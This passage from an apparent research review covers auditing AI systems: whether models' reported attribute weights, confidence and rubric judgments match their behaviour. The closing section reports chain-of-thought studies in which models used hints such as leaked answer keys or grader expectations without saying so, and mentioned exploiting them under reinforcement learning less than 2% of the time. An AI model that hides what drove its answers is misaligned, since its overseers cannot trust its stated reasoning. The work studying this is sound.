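The correlation between the reported and real weights is exactly 1, because each reported weight is a quarter of the real one, plus 40. Yet someone who relied on the report would expect three extra points of ceiling height to make up for losing two points of quiet, when ceiling height has no effect on the choice. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the trade-offs between attributes unchanged, but adding a constant to them can distort those trade-offs.

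An auditor can catch such errors by using the reported weights to predict new choices, especially between options that differ mainly on attributes the system reports weighting lightly. In the example, the predictions would fail whenever ceiling height decided the choice.

### Stored facts about the model

A model's accurate report could be a fact it learned in training, with no connection to what happens inside the network during a decision, just as people can know that they are vegetarian without watching themselves choose lunch. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise this possibility about Plunkett and colleagues' results. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that an outsider could not work out from the input, and the model must produce it from a representation *of* those states, rather than by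 using them as it would for any other task.

Singh and colleagues agree that the random weights rule out guessing from the input, but whether the second condition is met is still unresolved. Their experiments tested other claims of introspection, so the results provide no direct evidence about reported weights. Plunkett and colleagues had already acknowledged that training on choices might have taught the models, as a side effect, to give accurate reports without introspection.

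*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It cites an experiment in which a model could describe a new taste for risk that came only from steering its internal activity, and it attributes such self-knowledge at least partly to introspection. Atkinson and colleagues also found, in internal tests, that models that reported accurately used more of the same parts of the network for choosing and reporting than models that reported inaccurately. This makes it less likely that reports come from a separate stored description, but choices and reports could still both draw on the same stored preference.

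An auditor who only wants to check whether declared weights match the system's usual behaviour can ignore this dispute, because comparing them with recovered weights answers that question whatever the source of the report. The source matters when someone wants to rely on a report where nobody has measured the weights, such as in a new kind of decision or under a new system prompt. Suppose an assistant usually weights quiet and daylight equally, but weights quiet more heavily when a client mentions working from home. If its report comes from a stored fact about its usual preferences, it may still report equal weights for that client.

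To test for this, the auditor can recover the weights with and without the mention of working from home and ask for a report each time. If the weights change and the report does not, the report at best describes an average. Training on accurate reports may not solve the problem. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) notes that models trained this way had improved within the settings the training targeted, but researchers had not shown that the improvement carried over to different task formats.

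### Naming the main factor in one decision

Users often want to know the main reason for a single decision rather than a full set of weights. The weights alone don't identify that reason, because a factor's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that factor. If two drugs are equally safe, safety contributes nothing to the choice between them, however heavily the system weights it.

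*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* compared the attribute that a model named as most important with the one that contributed most according to a regression on its earlier choices. It tested four small or medium-sized models, each with and without reasoning, on choices between drugs, policies and software. The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' new choices, but the named attribute matched the regression's top attribute in only 61.0% of answers. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5 nano without reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5 mini with reasoning on policies.

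Errors in the regression account for part of this gap. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if it named the attribute that best supported the option the regression predicted. In the roughly 20% of cases where the model chose the other option, a sensible explanation would name a different attribute and be counted as wrong. If no explanation in those cases was counted as correct, the share of correct explanations in the remaining cases would be about 76%.

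When the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the new attribute in at most 0.3% of answers, and the regression rarely found it to be the main factor. The models' stated reasons were therefore a fair guide to which attributes mattered at all, but less reliable about which mattered most.

### Rubrics that leave the weights open

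Developers often use LLM judges, language models that grade or compare other systems' outputs, to rank models and supply training rewards. A judge usually gets a rubric, a written list of criteria, but many rubrics don't specify how much each criterion should count.

Suppose someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways to travel, and response B recommends one in a few words. The rubric has two criteria, offering a choice (weight 0.7) and being brief (weight 0.3). A passes only the first and B only the second, so A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

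The example simplifies a four-criterion one from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* by Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026). They argue that a rubric supports a winner only if the same response wins under every weighting the rubric allows. If w is the weight on offering a choice, A's lead is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1, so A wins whenever w is above 0.5. A rubric without weights allows any value of w, so it does not determine a winner. An operator who could not name an exact weight could still determine the winner by declaring that w lies between 0.55 and 0.8, because A wins throughout that range.

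Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test what judges do when criteria conflict. It uses simple tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion, and five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main version, the judge saw only which response was better on each criterion, so it could not misjudge the responses. The instructions allowed it to pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response had an advantage, the judge had to answer that the winner was undetermined. The instructions banned weights, priorities and majority votes.

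Six open models, running without reasoning, answered correctly on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. They often broke the rule on the 1,345 pairs with one:

| Model | Conflicts where it picked a winner | Conflicts where it picked the same response after a label swap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
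| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |

The last column totals 577 cases. In each, the model picked the response that was better on more criteria, as a judge with equal weights would, so it followed a weighting that its instructions ruled out. Many of the other picks depended on the labels. In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the same label both times, whichever response carried it, which reflects a position bias rather than any weighting of the criteria.

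With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on similar lists of results. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also followed the rule when it had to read and score the responses itself. It picked no winner in any of 400 presentations of a conflict.

The outcome changed when Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same responses without a rule for trade-offs. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, although its own scores showed a conflict every time. The output format also differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the change. These 176 verdicts are not strictly mismatches, because nobody had declared a weight for them to contradict. But the judge had to supply its own trade-off, and in 119 of the 176 cases it did not state the assumption behind its choice, so a reader could not have told what the trade-off was.

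### How judges differ in their weights

If judges fill in missing weights themselves, those weights may differ between judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences among 21 LLM judges, using 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response overall and, in separate requests, compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail.

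Judges who chose different winners still tended to agree about the attributes. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, Cao and colleagues found 85.9% agreement on attributes between judges who chose different winners, compared with 91.9% between judges who chose the same one. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful.

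Judges disagreed more than the average suggests on attributes that matter a lot. When they chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time about which response was more factually accurate, so differences in weights cannot explain every disagreement. But when two judges both gave consistent answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of those, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Differences in weights remain a likely explanation for those cases.

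Cao and colleagues then estimated each judge's weights with a logistic regression of its overall choices on its attribute judgments. Each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data (reliability of .91 or more), but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only .61. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

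These estimates are less reliable than Plunkett and colleagues' estimates for their models. The attributes of the responses were not randomised, so the regression can assign one attribute's effect to another. The stable differences between judges are better evidence than the weight on any single attribute.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a judge's verdict its own criterion scores can explain. They had four judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict in the same reply. They predicted the verdict from the five scores, first with a weighted sum and then with a more flexible formula that included squares and products. The table shows the share of variation in verdicts that neither formula could explain.

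| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 87–91% |

A large unexplained share could mean that the judge relied on something outside the rubric, that its verdicts were erratic, or that it adjusted its weights to the type of question, as instructed. Feuer and colleagues asked the judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for each type of question, so a judge that did this well would have used different weights for a coding question and a request for advice. A single formula for all questions would count that variation as unexplained. An auditor could distinguish this cause from the other two by fitting a separate formula to each type of question.

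Rank correlations between the scores on most criteria were also above .93. When criteria rise and fall together, almost any weighting produces the same ranking, so one can infer little about the weights from the verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a different statistic in the study, a measure of reliability, because it depends partly on how much the sampled answers differ in quality. The share of explained variation also depends partly on these differences, so it is safest to compare judges on the same set of answers.

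### Keeping a judge to its declared weights

The most direct remedy is to have the judge score each criterion and let ordinary software compute the verdict. Pan and colleagues recommend this, along with recording any trade-off the operator adds. If the declared weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the software applies them exactly. If the rubric contains no weights and the criteria conflict, the software returns no winner.

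A criterion can have more or less influence on the total score than its weight suggests. Suppose correctness has a weight of 60 and style 40, and the judge scores both from 1 to 5. If every answer gets a 4 or 5 for correctness while the style scores range from 1 to 5, correctness can separate two answers by at most 60 points and style by up to 160. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a rubric that rewards a clear recommendation under three headings counts it three times. An operator should check how widely the scores on each criterion vary and how strongly they correlate before settling on weights.

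Operators who cannot choose exact weights can declare a range. Pan and colleagues tried this on a dataset of human judgments with four criteria, letting each weight vary from 0.20 to 0.40. If a response is better on three criteria and worse on one, the three have a combined weight of at least 0.60 and the fourth has at most 0.40, so the same response wins throughout the range. Using the range settled 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons than a rule without trade-offs did. Where the human rater also picked a winner, the result differed from the rater's choice in 3.9% of the added cases and 0.9% of the cases that needed no trade-off.

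A correctly calculated total can still give the wrong verdict if the scores behind it are inaccurate. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues applied the rule without trade-offs to people's own criterion scores, and the result contradicted their overall preferences in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they substituted the average scores of three other people, this rose to 28.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol had a similar problem. Despite the explicit rule, it picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers on pairs where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Each of these verdicts followed correctly from the model's own scores, which showed no conflict, so better weighting would not have helped.

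Scoring one criterion at a time may reduce halo effects, in which a good overall impression raises every score. When Feuer and colleagues scored criteria separately instead of together, the raw scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models under test stayed the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods using benchmarks with human ratings. With either method, judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on graded-scale criteria, and they often made the same mistakes. Adding a second judge may therefore leave many wrong scores uncorrected.

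Mistakes on heavily weighted criteria change a total score the most, and these criteria are not always the easiest to score. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges scored 931 criteria for each of three AI research tools. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was .48 on criteria with a weight of 1, .57 on those with a weight of 2 and .53 on the core criteria, which had a weight of 3.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of setting criterion weights while keeping the criterion scores fixed. The first gave every criterion the same weight. In the second, GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights at once. In the third, GPT-4.1 compared the importance of two criteria at a time, with each pair presented in both orders, and the researchers computed weights from the results. When the comparisons contradicted each other too much, for instance by placing A above B, B above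 C and C above A, GPT-4.1 went through them again. The table shows how often the response with the higher weighted total was also the one labeled as preferred in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned at once | Weights from paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
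| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Weights that the model assigned all at once did little better than equal weights, and slightly worse on two of the six benchmarks. Paired comparisons did best on all six, although the researchers tuned two of the method's settings for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated its results. When an operator asks a model to write a weighted rubric, the model's weights may be no better than equal weights.

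An operator can also estimate the weights from examples of the verdicts they want. Cao and colleagues left their judges' attribute judgments unchanged and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labelled examples per dataset, refitting the weights worked better than further training for all four judges they compared. With all the labels, further training did better for three of the four, perhaps because it can also change the attribute judgments and capture trade-offs that a weighted sum can't.

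Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, propose weighting each criterion by how certain the judge is about it. They ask the judge the same question in six wordings and give less weight to criteria on which the answers vary. In their example, five criteria count equally, and a curt reply to an anxious job applicant beats a warm one by 4 to 3 because the judge wrongly credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone. Giving that uncertain judgment less weight would limit the effect of the error. But an essential criterion that is hard to judge would also lose influence, so the weights in use would no longer be the ones the operator declared.

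Writing the criteria into the judge's prompt gives less control than any of these methods. Cao and colleagues wrote a rubric naming the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, without numerical weights. With the rubric, the weights recovered from the judges' choices moved closer to the target weights on three of the four judges. On the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, they moved further away even though agreement with the labels rose from 63.8% to 66.8%, so a judge's verdicts can improve without its weights getting closer to the intended ones.

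None of these experiments gave a judge numerical weights and measured whether its overall verdicts followed them. An operator whose judge must produce the overall verdict itself can test this with pairs of responses in which each response wins on a different criterion by a similar margin. The judge should favour one response when the rubric weights the criteria 70 to 30 and the other when it weights them 30 to 70. Trying several weightings in between shows where the verdict changes. If it changes at 60 to 40 rather than near 50 to 50, the judge is either giving one criterion more weight than the rubric does or rating the difference on that criterion as larger than the operator intended. The judge's separate scores for the two criteria can help distinguish these explanations.

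## Checking whether a system acts on its own confidence

A system that is 95% sure of its answer should usually give it, but one that is only 40% sure may do better to say that it doesn't know, ask a person for help or reconsider. To check whether a system acts on its confidence, an auditor can ask the system how confident it is, offer it a choice with stated payoffs, and compare its behaviour with the confidence threshold those payoffs imply.

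### The threshold that payoffs imply

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 and abstaining earns 0. If the system is right with probability p, answering earns an average of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p is above 75%. A system that reports 60% and answers anyway loses 0.6 points on average by its own estimate. One that reports 90% and abstains gives up 0.6 points. Both have acted against their reported confidence.

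More generally, if a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l and the alternative earns a, the system should answer when p exceeds

(l + a)/(g + l).

The alternative to answering could be asking an expert for help. If the expert always supplies the right answer but asking deducts half a point, asking scores 0.5, and the confidence threshold for answering rises from 75% to 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

A single set of payoffs can't distinguish a system that follows them from one that happens to be about as cautious as they require. It is better to repeat the same questions with several costs:

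| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Best action at a reported 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | Abstain |

These thresholds assume that the system maximises its average score. A system that avoids risk might reasonably require more confidence than the table lists, but it should still require more as the penalty rises.

Whether a system acts on its confidence is separate from whether that confidence is calibrated. A system that reports 90% confidence and answers rather than abstaining has acted on its report, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time.

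The auditor also has to decide when to ask for the confidence. As with trust ratings, asking just before the decision may change the decision, but in a separate conversation the model may reach a different confidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measured how much reported probabilities depend on the reasoning before them, by sampling several pieces of reasoning about the same case and asking for a probability several times after each. In the two models tested this way, differences in reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the reported probabilities. An auditor can avoid both problems by copying a conversation after the reasoning, then asking for the confidence in one copy and the decision in the other.

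### Whether models follow stated payoffs

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models told about penalties for wrong answers mostly failed to use their confidence well in deciding when to abstain. Their reported confidence was informative, but they kept answering when penalties were high. They lost many more points than they would have by abstaining whenever their reported confidence fell below the best threshold. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, also found that confidence elicited on fixed question sets did not match what models did in interactive tasks.

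Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that stronger models do better. They tested nine models on kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. In each setting, the models reported how likely an event was and made a series of yes-or-no decisions that depended on it. The researchers expressed each decision threshold in three equivalent ways. For a threshold of one third, they either stated the threshold, said that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it did not.

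Smolin and Wilder compared three models in detail: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B. Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. The thresholds of weaker models depended on the wording, and these models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, which could reflect risk aversion. For the best models, a single reported probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as all the remaining responses combined.

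An operator can also have ordinary software apply the threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). After the model proposed an answer, they asked it whether the answer was true, and used separate calibration questions to convert the token probabilities of "True" and "False" into a confidence. The software showed the answer only if this confidence exceeded the threshold, which was 65% or 85%. On a set of trivia questions, it showed 20.2% of the answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. When the researchers trained a separate copy of the model to judge the answers, the software showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Training the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining produced no consistent gains.

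On a second set of questions, both versions of the software scored lower than they would have by never answering. Both followed the threshold exactly, so the problem was inaccurate confidence estimates, which the researchers had calibrated only on the trivia questions. Strict grading may have lowered the scores further by rejecting some valid answers.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

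A model might abstain because a question looks hard or concerns an unfamiliar topic, without using its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases, all using factual questions with four options.

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 questions. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer it chose and rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on other questions. In a separate request, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right.

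In the second phase, GPT-4o got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and was told that it was better to be safe than sorry. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered the rest with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The token-based confidence from the first phase predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

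A logistic regression showed that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The prompt stated no payoffs, so this threshold can't be judged right or wrong, but it would be the right one if the penalty for a wrong answer were 3.3 times the reward for a right answer. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, and by the fitted curve GPT-4o would still abstain about a quarter of the time at 100% confidence. Confidence was the best of the predictors tested, but it left much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

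The third phase used steering, which changes a model's internal activity. GPT-4o does not allow access to that activity, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, did the same for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and used the difference between the two averages as the pattern to add or subtract. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the pattern at full strength reduced this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 53.7% when the pattern was added and 59.2% when it was subtracted.

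Steering clearly changed abstention, but perhaps not through confidence alone. The researchers had chosen the high- and low-confidence questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option, so the steering pattern may also contain a direct tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model converts confidence into abstention. But the model abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability, so the probability shift behind the 67% is partly the same thing as the decision it is meant to explain.

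In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less when its confidence was higher, but it did not apply the threshold accurately. With a confidence of 80%, it should have abstained only at thresholds above 80%, but according to the fitted model, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. With a confidence of 60%, it did so at about 10%, and with a confidence of 100%, at about 82%. It was too cautious throughout this range, and each extra point of confidence raised the threshold at which it abstained half the time by 1.8 points instead of one.

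The corresponding figure was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma almost never abstained under the prompt used for GPT-4o until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. An auditor who tried only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma's confidence barely affected its decisions.

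These comparisons use token-based confidence, and a model may follow its reported confidence more or less closely than that. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped to predict abstention even after controlling for the other, although reported confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether reported confidence is about being right

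Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this difference further. A model answered a question and reported its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran then scored the confidence on two tasks:

- **Predicting abstention:** the chance that an answer the model kept had a higher confidence than one it withheld.
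- **Predicting correctness:** the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one.

On both scores, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The decision-truth gap is the abstention score minus the correctness score. If a model's confidence scores 0.76 on abstention and 0.60 on correctness, the gap is 0.16.

That was also the average gap for reported confidence across eight models, four sets of questions, and several versions of the prompts. The average gap for token-based confidence was close to zero. The gap for reported confidence was about as large in models that reason before answering as in those that don't.

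A system that acts perfectly on accurate confidence will usually have a positive gap, so a positive gap does not by itself show a mismatch between confidence and behaviour. Suppose a calibrated system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and follows the 75% threshold. It keeps all the answers at 90% and withholds all those at 60%, so its confidence predicts abstention perfectly and scores 1. But 10 of the answers at 90% are wrong and 60 of those at 60% are right, so its confidence scores only 0.70 at predicting correctness. The gap between the two scores is 0.30.

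Kumaran therefore ran a second test on the four models that did not reason first. This test removed the part of reported confidence that token-based confidence could predict, leaving how much more or less confidence a model reported than its token probabilities suggested. This remainder had a median score of 0.64 on abstention and 0.49 on correctness, though it should have predicted almost nothing if reported confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. The part of token-based confidence that reported confidence could not predict scored 0.63 on abstention and 0.69 on correctness.

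Kumaran concludes that reported confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. The models may instead have used a misleading cue, such as how familiar an answer sounded, to estimate whether they were right. Such a cue would also affect both the reported confidence and the later decision without predicting correctness. The similarity of the two requests could also have made their results agree more closely, since both asked the model to assess an answer it had already given.

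Evidence from inside the models suggests that the similarity between the requests is not the whole explanation. A simple classifier used Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining, to predict whether it would later abstain. This classifier scored 0.94, while a similar one predicting whether the answer was correct scored 0.66. Kumaran also built a steering pattern from activity at this point and removed the part it shared with token-based confidence. Steering with the remainder still changed how often the model abstained. This experiment avoids one weakness of the earlier steering experiment because its pattern came from activity before the abstention option appeared.

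The findings on the effect of confidence and on its accuracy are compatible, because a model's confidence can influence whether it abstains even if it is a poor guide to whether the model is right. Similarly, a heating system can follow its thermometer exactly even if sunlight on the wall distorts the reading. Changing the reading changes the heating, and the reading predicts the heating better than it predicts the room's temperature. A model's confidence can still be of some use as a guide, because the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination of model and question set.

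A report of 90% may therefore accurately predict what the model will do but mislead a user who reads it as the chance that the answer is correct. In the models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities, where available, predicted correctness better than reported confidence did. In reasoning models, reported confidence was the better predictor in four of the seven comparisons, perhaps because the probability of the final answer no longer reflects the uncertainty in the reasoning before it.

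### Beliefs and actions during reasoning

An agent that acts step by step also depends on its beliefs about its surroundings. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a grid drawn in text where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. To estimate its beliefs, they trained classifiers to read its position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They also asked it questions in separate requests, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

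They then inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value that a move loses compared with the best move under the estimated beliefs. Suppose those beliefs give moving up a 70% chance of reaching a position worth 2 and a 30% chance of reaching one worth 0. Moving up is then worth 1.4 on average. If moving right is certain to reach a position worth 1 and the model moves right, the gap is 0.4.

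Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The gap measures the value lost, not how often moves departed from beliefs. Some of it probably comes from errors in the estimates, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% with it. Estimated beliefs also became vaguer after reasoning, which makes the expected values of different moves more alike. This could shrink the gap even if the model's choices were no more consistent.

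Direct questions provide simpler evidence. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases because they were failures, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. In a larger set, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those changes, all six of its reported beliefs about its current situation were correct both before and after.

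These interruptions also showed when the model settled on a move. Over 1,276 decisions, its preferred move changed six times on average, with the last change a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model committed to a move in the text, and its preferred move had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The accuracy of the reported beliefs barely changed around that point, from 82.8% to 83.0%.

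Changing the reasoning text could still change a move the model had settled on. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched its preference in 62.5% of cases, even though it had given at least 95% probability to the move it eventually made. Confidence reported at the end of the reasoning may therefore describe a choice that the model settled on much earlier. An auditor can check this by asking for both confidence and a decision at several points in the reasoning.

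### Changing an answer after advice

Confidence should also determine when a system changes its answer. Suppose a question has two options, and an adviser who is right with probability r disagrees with the system's answer. By Bayes' rule, the system should switch if its confidence is below r and keep its answer if it is above r. For example, if the system is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time, the system's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer.

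The 2025 preprint *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* describes experiments in which Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities, received advice attributed to another LLM with a stated accuracy, and then made a final choice. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, by Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and others, in 2026. The researchers sometimes hid the model's first answer before it made its final choice. They measured its confidence from rescaled token probabilities, so they did not need to ask the model for it.

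Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence even when it received no advice. Averaged over all conditions, the increase was 21 percentage points. The model changed 13.1% of its answers when they were visible and 32.5% when they were hidden.

Further experiments narrowed down the cause. In a task where the model had to pick the even number, the researchers replaced its correct answers with wrong ones. The model changed 74.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own answers when it could see them, so it was not simply copying what it saw. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another LLM, the effect disappeared, and the model changed about a third of the answers whether it could see them or not.

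The model gave opposing advice too much weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. The table compares the confidence level below which the model should have switched answers with the level below which it switched more than half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Should switch below | Mostly switched below |
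|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question provides no information, yet the model usually switched its answer unless its confidence was above 77%. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. The researchers could not test this in OpenAI's o1-preview because it did not expose its token probabilities. Like the other models, though, o1-preview kept its answers more often when it could see them.

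In a normal conversation, a model can see its earlier answer, and its bias toward that answer partly cancels its tendency to give opposing advice too much weight. When Gemma 3 12B received opposing advice with its answer hidden, its final confidence in that answer averaged 30 points below the Bayesian figure. With the answer visible, it averaged 9 points above. An auditor who tested only the visible condition would find a fairly small error and could miss the two larger ones that produce it.

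## What reasoning traces, attention and internal activity can show about weight

The tests described so far require an auditor to repeat a decision many times with altered inputs. Examining what the system already produces, such as its written reasoning, citations or internal activity, would be quicker. These contain clues about what influenced a decision, but they can miss an influence completely and rarely show how large it was.

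### Whether written reasoning mentions an influence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, looks like a record of what the model considered. To test whether it mentions a known influence, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer with the hint, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

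The best-known experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

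Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with openly available parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. The overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token had little to do with its rate, but the kind of hint mattered a lot:

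| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

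Models acknowledged hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules. Their traces more often left out ordinary influences, such as a professor's opinion, which are of more interest to an auditor of trust ratings. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate in the original experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of judging the same traces, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. It also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh of the 12 models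 (68.3%) to first (98.9%).

Some of the apparent failures to disclose a hint may be chance changes of answer. If a model changes 9% of its answers when a question is repeated, and a third of those changes land on the hinted option, then 3% of all runs would count as influenced although the hint did nothing. In Young's test, only 20.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers counted as changed by hints, so chance on that scale would account for about one in seven of those cases. *CRoS* (2026) describes a design that reduces this problem. It uses open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer, and includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

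Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of Young's traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt asked them only to select an option, so some of the answers may have been too short to discuss reasons.

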